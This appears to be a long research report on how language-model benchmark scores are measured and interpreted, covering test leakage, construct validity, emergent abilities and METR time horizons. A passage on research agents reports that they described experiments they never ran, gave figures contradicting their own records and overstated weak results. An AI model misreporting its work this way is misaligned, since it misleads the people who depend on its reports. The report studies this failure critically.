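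Zhang and colleagues then tested whether memorization explained the drops. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Models that assigned the GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had almost no drop, even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral-based model, had one of the largest drops but did not assign the questions an especially high probability. Developers could have caused such a drop without leaking any questions, by training on very similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that scored best on GSM8K.

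These results put a rough limit on how much leakage contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores. Scores rose by about 75 points between Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model in 2021 and the best models of June 2024, which had passed 95%. The largest drop in the study was 8 points, and inflation of that size would account for about a tenth of the gain. For the record-setting models, leakage's share was close to zero.

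Comparing a model's scores on GSM1k and GSM8K can't show whether it was trained on a huge number of similar problems. The problems in the two tests closely resemble each other, so such a model would do equally well on both.

### Training for the test task

Developers can raise a language model's benchmark scores without leaking the test by training it on similar questions, much as a school can raise exam results by having pupils practise. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and do not consider it misconduct. Some developers add question-and-answer examples to the initial training data, and others choose their data mixture partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

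The researchers tested 56 open models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those from before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such methods. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the researchers estimated the advantage of being newer at the same level of compute:

accuracy = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the chance level and C is the amount of compute used in training. The value c is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and a is how fast they rise from there. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute.

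Newer models led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Researchers then trained every model on the same additional data before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the lead became too small to be statistically significant.

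Another experiment helps to distinguish practice with a question format from memorised answers. Evaluators usually score ARC-Challenge and the everyday-reasoning test HellaSwag one option at a time, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Newer models had no special advantage when scored this way, but they outperformed older ones when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options visible. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had more likely become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

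However, the results for MMLU and GSM8K mean different things. The practice questions for MMLU were largely about reading comprehension, so they probably taught the older models how to choose between four options but can hardly have taught them much law or virology. The 600,000 mathematics problems used for GSM8K can teach a model mathematics. The older models caught up after practice, which suggests that the newer ones got their lead from similar practice, but doesn't show that the lead was illusory.

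The comparison also holds compute constant, whereas the best models' scores rose partly because developers used far more compute. A 7-point advantage from practice would be a small part of the rise of more than 45 points on MMLU since GPT-3. It would still be enough to reorder two competing models, and the researchers found that rankings changed considerably after they gave every model the same practice.

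#### Practice and reasoning

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) examines whether the same explanation applies to models trained to reason. It compares Qwen2.5-Math, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with versions that other teams had trained further on mathematical reasoning. In the published scores, these versions led by 27 points on average.

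Wang and Heckel briefly trained all the models with reinforcement learning before testing them. In the first stage, a model practised on one problem with a known answer, mainly to learn the format. In the second, it practised on the test's own questions without seeing the answers. It tried each question many times, and the training rewarded whichever answer it gave most often.

After this, the gap almost disappeared. The second stage supplied no correct answers, so the original model must already have been able to solve many problems it had failed in the published tests. When the researchers let models practise on only half of MATH-500, the models did almost as well on the other half, which suggests that they had not just adapted to particular questions.

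One group of models, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its much stronger model R1, kept a consistent advantage. This suggests that they had learned something practice alone could not bring out. The experiment covers only small models, mostly from one family, and does not show how much of the progress from GPT-4o to o1 was due to practice. But it shows that a 27-point gain from a new training method can come mostly from better use of abilities the model already has.

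### Questions written after a model's training

The most direct way to rule out leakage is to test a model on questions written after its training. New competition problems appear every year, and the best systems have done well on them too, including those at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for leakage in a group of frontier models. They used the 2025 problems from AIME, the American high-school competition, which became public that February. Models released before then could not have trained on the problems, while later models might have. Later models are also better at mathematics in general, so the researchers used each model's score on MATH-500 to predict its AIME score:

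logit(AIME score) = a + b × logit(MATH-500 score) + g × L

L is 1 for models released after the AIME problems and 0 for the others. The logit of a score p is log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near the top, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. If later models had benefited from leaked problems, they should have done better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted, and g would be positive.

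With 90 observations, g was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The researchers found no clear sign of inflated scores, though they could not rule out a modest effect. The method would also miss leakage from MATH-500 itself, since that test is older than all the models.

The same study estimates the highest score that a model with 13 billion parameters could realistically reach at different dates. This score rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest problems in MATH, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Both tests are public, so leakage alone probably would not produce such a large difference, although MATH has been available for three years longer. Better training in reasoning would explain the difference, because a small model can learn a method for solving equations more easily than it can store facts from dozens of subjects.

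The evidence on leakage is strongest for mathematics, where researchers can write new problems and check the answers. Leakage accounts for little of the rise in the best mathematics scores. GPT-5.2 Pro's results on the FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI support this conclusion. For tests of knowledge such as MMLU and GPQA, this report's evidence is less direct, and leakage could have added a few points without anyone noticing. That is too little to explain a 50-point rise, but it is more than the gap between first and fifth place near the top of a saturated test.

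## Does a high score show the ability that the test is named for?

A test can have a perfect answer key and secret questions and still mislead people, because it may not measure what its name suggests. GPT-6 Astra answers 96% of GPQA Diamond correctly, and people might conclude that it can do the work of a graduate scientist. That conclusion depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability that people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. A benchmark replaces an abstract ability, such as reasoning, with particular tasks and a way of scoring them, so the usefulness of its scores depends on how well those tasks and that scoring represent the ability.

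### From exam answers to scientific work

In a question like the one about dwarf mice, the solver gets the name of the disabled gene, a description of the matings and four possible answers. A graduate student who came across the same effect in a laboratory would start with only a few litters that had an unexpected number of dwarfs. The cause might be a mislabelled cage, or it might matter which parent a disabled gene comes from.

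The student could find out faster which explanation is right by mating a female that has one disabled copy with a normal male. Among 12 pups, the student should expect no dwarfs if only the father's copy counts, and about 6 if a disabled copy from either parent is enough. Counting more pups from the original mating would be slower, because the two explanations predict about 3 and about 5 dwarfs among 12 pups, and chance could easily produce that difference. Thinking of the better experiment is a large part of the work, and the exam question doesn't require it.

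Getting from a high score on GPQA Diamond to "can do a graduate scientist's work" takes at least six steps:

| What has to be true of the model | Does GPQA Diamond test it? |
|---|---|
| It can answer new questions of the same kind | Partly, though only about 19 of the 198 questions are in biology |
| It can answer without seeing four options | No |
| It can choose a question worth asking and an experiment that would settle it | No |
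| It can carry out the work over days or weeks | No |
| It notices when a result is wrong, though nobody has an answer key | Only within a single chain of reasoning |
| It does all this reliably enough for other people to depend on it | No |

Employers and universities make a similar inference about people, and it often works. Someone who can answer graduate-level chemistry questions has usually spent years in laboratories and learned skills there that the exam did not test. A model may have learned the same chemistry from text and from practice problems with known answers. It may also have learned the other skills, since a great deal of text describes how scientists work, but its exam score is much weaker evidence of them than a person's score would be.

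Psychologists say that a test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of an ability. GPQA Diamond covers difficult reasoning about established science fairly well but covers scientific work poorly. It was not meant to certify scientists, so this gap is not a design flaw.

### The case against "general" tests

Critics made this kind of objection before GPQA existed. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares the best-known benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook. The museum is supposed to show everything in the world, but its rooms are an odd mixture, including a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall. Finally the visitor, Grover, opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

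Their main examples are GLUE and SuperGLUE, whose creators presented them as general tests of language understanding, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. No theory of language determined which tasks went into SuperGLUE, and the organisers chose among other researchers' proposals partly for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. Neither GLUE nor SuperGLUE systematically covered negation or how context changes what a speaker means.

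Raji and colleagues also object that these tests mix knowledge of language with knowledge of the world. One BoolQ question asks whether *Designated Survivor* was filmed in the White House, and the passage mentions only Toronto. A model that gets it wrong may have misread the passage or may not know where the White House is, and the score does not show which.

Averaging over many tasks also hides the fact that some tasks need higher accuracy than others. Raji and colleagues quoted the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises, but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. They also worried about how companies use the scores. Microsoft said that DeBERTa's result on SuperGLUE marked "an important milestone toward general AI", even though it cautioned that the model was not at the human level.

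The museum comparison would also rule out opinion polls if its only point were that a test is finite. A poll of 1,000 voters can describe a country of millions because the pollsters know who the voters are and can draw a fair sample. The more serious problem is that nobody has listed what "language understanding" includes, so nobody can sample it fairly. "Multiple-choice questions in graduate physics" is much easier to define, and a model's score on such questions is good evidence of how it would do on others like them.

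Part of the criticism is also out of date. In 2021, developers usually fine-tuned a model separately for each task, so a high average could come from about nine versions, each tuned for a single task. One unchanged model now does all those tasks and many others, which is evidence of breadth, though it does not show how well the model will do on a task that no test includes. Raji and colleagues recommended keeping benchmarks for specific, clearly defined tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as by analysing a system's errors or removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

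### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark creators deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out most of the irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine specialists then read the remaining 522 and kept the 445 that presented a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

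| What the benchmark or its paper does | Share of the 445 (%) |
|---|---|
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3 |
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2 |
| Gives evidence that it measures this ability | 53.4 |
| Compares itself with other tests of similar abilities | 35.2 |
| Compares models with people | 32.4 |
| Compares its tasks with a more realistic setting | 31.2 |
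| Uses error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10 |

A definition does not always make clear what the test measures. Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of abilities that researchers define in conflicting ways or have no clear definition for, such as "harmlessness".

The review's percentages are rough because the reviewers had to make many judgement calls. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without formal peer review. It mostly records what the creators of a test wrote about it, and how thoroughly they defend the test may not reflect how well it predicts real performance.

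Two of the review's examples show that a test's validity depends on what its scores are used to claim. Competition problems from AIME use numbers that work out neatly, because the contestants have no calculators. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle large, awkward numbers. GSM8K requires reading, logic and arithmetic, and Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics problems. They consider it less valid as a test of logical reasoning, because it does not isolate that skill from the other two. They recommend measuring such component skills separately.

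Results from realistic data may not carry over to real use either. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outsiders checked it in hospitals. It was not a language model, but the example shows why psychologists ask separately whether a test predicts performance in the setting where people will use the result.

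### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability, the last step in the table above. Google DeepMind released the test on 24 November 2026, with 544 prompts that most people should find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

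The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Researchers can use the variants to measure whether a model solves a simple problem every time instead of only once.

Suppose a model answers three prompts in a family correctly 99% of the time and the fourth 60% of the time. If it tries each prompt once, there are three ways to describe how it does:

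- Average accuracy: (99 + 99 + 99 + 60) / 4 ≈ 89%
- Chance of at least one correct answer: 1 − 0.01³ × 0.4, or almost exactly 100%
- Chance of four correct answers: 0.99³ × 0.6 ≈ 58%

Most published scores are averages like the first. Kelly and colleagues use a strict measure like the third, called family pass⁴, which requires a model to succeed consistently across both the variants and repeated runs.

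The study tested 18 models. The top five scored 96% to 98% on a single try, and 100% on the lenient measure, which required only one success in a family. On the strict measure, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. Some smaller, faster models did far worse, and the largest gap between a model's lenient and strict scores was 80 points.

For the top models, a small error rate would by itself produce a drop of about this size. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The strict score therefore makes the practical effect of the other 3% much easier to see, though the 97% had not completely hidden it. Small error rates add up over a long task, as they do over the steps of a word problem.

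Kelly and colleagues' choice of questions also affects the scores. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This adversarial filtering is mild, since a prompt that each model answers correctly 97% of the time still has a 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46% chance of being kept. But they also selected prompts on which a failure would look absurd, so the test probably overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions.

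Most of the failures are not direct evidence about text-only exams such as GPQA either, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. But scientists in a laboratory have to read instruments, images and graphs. A model that can solve a graduate physics problem but sometimes miscounts mugs may also misread a gauge, although Kelly and colleagues did not test that.

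### Research without an answer key

The middle steps in the table, choosing a good question and noticing when the work has gone wrong, are hard to test because there is no answer key. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology, but they doubt forecasts that it will soon automate AI research, because most of the evidence for them comes from verifiable tasks.

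A plausible reason for such a gap is that models have been trained most on the kind of problem that the exams test. The training that produced DeepSeek-R1 rewarded answers that a program could check, and exams with answer keys contain the same sort of problem.

Kapoor and colleagues' own evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment based on two papers. Two teams had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. The experimenters gave the central question of each paper to an AI agent, a model that uses tools to take many actions. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access, computing power for experiments and $3,000 to spend on using the model. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

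One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed research directions close to those of the original teams. But they tested their ideas on small hand-made or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times, never received an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

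The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. They had spent months on their own papers, while the agents had six days, but the agents stopped early with money left, so more time might not have helped. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. Developers have since released stronger models. The experiment is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but showing that the gap is growing would require running the same test at two dates.

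AI-written papers have occasionally passed ordinary peer review, including one at the main ACL conference in 2025, with some human help in preparing the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues think these acceptances are weak evidence that a system reliably produces good research. A developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

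A larger study, *Into the Unknown* (2026), covers the natural sciences. Scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an unpublished idea for following up their own research, with a list of conditions a good paper must meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check of research integrity, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

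The grading was strict. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), GPT-6 Astra judged each paper four times against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a paper had to satisfy every criterion that counted at a stage to pass that stage. A paper with a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would meet all of them only 36% of the time, so the result of zero out of 135 does not mean that the papers were worthless. But reporting experiments that never took place is a serious failure in a scientist, and an employer could not detect it from a GPQA score.

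Agents can also struggle when success is easy to measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covers only one method so far, but it complicates Kapoor and colleagues' explanation because the agents had a number to improve and still fell far short. Part of the difficulty seems to be coming up with a new idea, not only judging one.

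Agents do much better on shorter tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They fail 75% of complex programming tasks that involve the software for running models. These tasks are closer to a scientist's daily work than any exam is, and the results suggest that performance depends heavily on the length and type of the task.

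All of this research took place on computers. None of the agents had to handle cells, chemicals or instruments, so the studies are only indirect evidence about laboratory work. They do test skills that also matter in a laboratory, such as planning a study and reporting it honestly.

### Scores that rise together

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that we can infer an ability from several tests together. Deveci and Ataman found that when a model improved on one benchmark, it generally improved on others of the same type. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by similar margins on GPQA Diamond and SuperGPQA, although different teams had built the two tests in different ways. Such agreement, which psychologists call convergent validity, would be unlikely if each test measured only its own peculiarities.

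They also expect a good test to agree less with tests of other abilities, and the reply is weaker on this point. Language models tend to improve on nearly everything as they get larger. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the common factor researchers extract from many test scores often reflects little more than model size. In a primary school, shoe size and reading scores rise together because older children have bigger feet and read better. Correlated scores on chemistry and law questions may likewise show that one model is bigger, or has had more training, without showing that the tests measure a shared ability.

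This may not matter to someone who only wants a prediction. If larger models also do better at research, exam scores will predict research ability, whatever the reason. But most of the correlated tests consist of short questions with checkable answers, so the correlations among them can't show how well they predict open-ended work.

Mathematics is the best example of exam results carrying over to other work. FrontierMath does not require proofs, but by late 2026 AI had helped to produce computer-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, which Kelly and colleagues cite as signs of how far the best models have come. Models that did well on exams went on to do something the exams had not tested, at a level very few people reach. This is strong evidence that high scores reflect more than skill at taking tests.

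Success at writing proofs is weaker evidence of ability in other sciences. A proof is open-ended work that can be checked unusually well, because software can verify every line within minutes or hours. A model can therefore discard thousands of failed attempts with little loss. An experiment also checks an idea, but it may take weeks, and it can fail because of a contaminated sample or a mislabelled cage even when the idea is right.

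## How can progress be tracked when the tests keep being replaced?

No single test covers the whole period from GPT-3 to the models of 2026. BoolQ could distinguish GPT-3 from smaller models, but fine-tuned systems had already reached the human score on it. Humanity's Last Exam distinguishes recent models from each other, but it would be too hard to distinguish GPT-3 from GPT-2, since even GPT-4o, released four years after GPT-3, scored only 2.7%. MMLU lasted longer than most, but the best scores on it have barely risen since 2024.

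Evaluators therefore have to combine several tests to track progress over a longer period. A simple average of current test scores does not work, because it falls whenever evaluators replace an easy test with a hard one. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates how hard each test is from the scores of models that took more than one test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people. Both methods have to convert scores into a measure of ability, and the choice of conversion can make the same progress look sudden or steady.

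### How the scoring rule shapes the curve

Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. On average it gets 5p digits right. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all five are right, which happens with probability p⁵.

| Accuracy on each digit (%) | Average digits right, out of 5 | Whole answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|
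| 50 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 8 |
| 70 | 3.5 | 17 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 33 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 59 |
| 99 | 4.95 | 95 |

If each new model were 10 points better per digit, a chart of per-digit accuracy would be a straight line, but a chart of exact-match accuracy would stay near the bottom for the first few models and then climb steeply. Between the last two rows, per-digit accuracy rises by only 9 points, while exact-match accuracy rises by 36.

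A pass mark has an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of an underlying score that grows with the logarithm of a model's size. If a benchmark records only whether the score is above a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at one size, even though the score itself grows smoothly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

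In 2022, a group led by Jason Wei described "emergent abilities" in language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the group called an ability emergent if models perform at chance level up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond that scale. Arithmetic with GPT-3 was one of the main examples. If such jumps are real, developers can't easily use small models to predict what a larger one will be able to do.

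Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were a "mirage" created by the scoring rule. When answers were long, the GPT-3 family's scores seemed to jump sharply and unpredictably under exact-match accuracy, but they changed smoothly under a measure that gave partial credit.

They also blamed small test sets. A model that solves one problem in 200 has about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems, so a weak ability can look like no ability. On 2,000 problems, the model would almost certainly get at least one right.

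GPT-3's scores support only part of this explanation. The largest version solved 80% of three-digit additions, and the next largest solved less than 10%. Since the answers have three or four digits, the formula above gives an accuracy per digit of about 94% for the largest version and at most 52% for the next largest. The gap is large on either measure, though exact match makes it look bigger. With no model between the two sizes, nobody can tell whether the change was gradual. At 94% per digit, the largest version should also have solved about 70% of five-digit additions, but it solved about 10%, so its accuracy on each digit must have been worse in longer sums.

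*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested Schaeffer's explanation on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test. It took copies of models saved at different points in training and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Besides accuracy, it used two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. On a four-option question, a model that gives 25% to every option scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. If it gives 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of the others, it scores 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12.

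All three measures began to improve only after the loss dropped below a certain level, so a partial-credit measure does not always remove the turning point. These experiments still do not show that an ability appears suddenly, because the loss itself falls gradually.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add, repeating the training from different random starting points. The results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any token of the answer. Plausibly, each model either learns a method for addition or does not, depending partly on luck.

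A survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), criticises how Schaeffer and colleagues searched for jumps in BIG-bench. Their emergence score divides the total rise by the median step from one model to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the score is 85 / 10 = 8.5. That was below their threshold for emergence, yet most people would call the last step a jump.

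Other researchers doubt that many of the abilities were new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute these abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a steep curve on an exact-match test is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. But exact match is still a better measure than partial credit for some purposes. A company deciding whether to let a model write invoices, for example, needs to know how often the whole total is right, because a total with one wrong digit is still wrong.

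### Putting different tests on one scale

Examiners face a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. They use item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. Epoch AI applies it to models and whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a test:

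C − D = (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard test, and a third model, released between them, has taken both. Let both tests have a slope of 0.1, and set the easy test's difficulty at 100.

| Model | Easy test (%) | Hard test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 | – |
| Middle | 90 | 20 |
| New | – | 70 |

- The old model scored 30% on the easy test, so it is 10 × ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −8.5 points from the test's difficulty, at 91.5.
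- The middle model scored 90% on the same test. That puts it 10 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 22.0 points above the difficulty, at 122.0.
- It scored 20% on the hard test and is therefore 13.9 points below that test's difficulty, which must be about 135.8.
- The new model scored 70% on the hard test. It is 8.5 points above the difficulty, at 144.3.

The new model is therefore about 53 points ahead of the old one on the common scale, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that the new model would get about 99% on the easy test and the old one about 1% on the hard test. On the easy test alone, the gain from the old model to the middle one would have looked like 60 points, and the gain from the middle one to the new one like 9. On the common scale, those gains are 30 and 22 points.

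The comparison depends on the middle model. If it had scored 95% instead of 90% on the easy test, the estimates for the middle model, the hard test and the new model would all have been 7.5 points higher. Near the top of a test, a few errors in the answer key could change a score by that much. To make the estimates more robust, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, with many models linking any two of them. It also excludes models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

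Slopes vary considerably between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning programming problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions. The two have the same difficulty, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. A gain of ten percentage points can therefore represent much more progress on one benchmark than on another.

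The formula depends only on differences, so the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, those two models should score 27% and 73%. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, has an index of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

### How fast the index has risen

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind introduced the method and found that capability had grown roughly in a straight line over time. The method did not use release dates or computing power, so this result did not come from an assumption that models improve steadily.

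With more data, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. Using a statistical fit, it estimated that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then checked whether a curve with a speed-up would have made better forecasts. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, measured how well each predicted the following months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. They did this for the index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and WeirdML.

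On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. Training by reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and heavier use of computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of one another, and it is unclear from the data which mattered most.

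WeirdML showed no speed-up. It allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR later estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR based this partly on the Epoch index and thought that most of the further speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research.

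### METR's time horizon

A point on Epoch AI's index has no meaning outside the index. METR wanted a measure in familiar units, and Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the result is right. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than an ordinary average. The model then tries each task six times with tools for running code. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, which has this form:

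chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes, h is the model's horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the model should complete 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. This is the same formula as the one behind Epoch AI's index if ln h is read as the model's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty. Unlike Epoch AI, METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks.

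A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about 2 hours, though people often read it as meaning that a model can work alone for that long. A model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

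The human times also come from people new to the project. An employee who knows the code would often finish sooner, so METR compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
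| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Those figures are approximate because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March. The Opus 4.6 result comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra result comes from METR's November update, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

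### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are shorter:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Latest trend, as reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

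If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 7.5 times that of Opus 4.5. That is nearly three doublings in about ten months, which is consistent with the latest estimate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar growth with its own set of cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, estimated in February 2026, down from an estimate of 8 months three months earlier. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

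Forecasters have also underestimated how fast this measure would grow. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th-percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she guessed higher because growth seemed to be speeding up. By November the best model was at about the top of her range.

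### The shortage of long tasks

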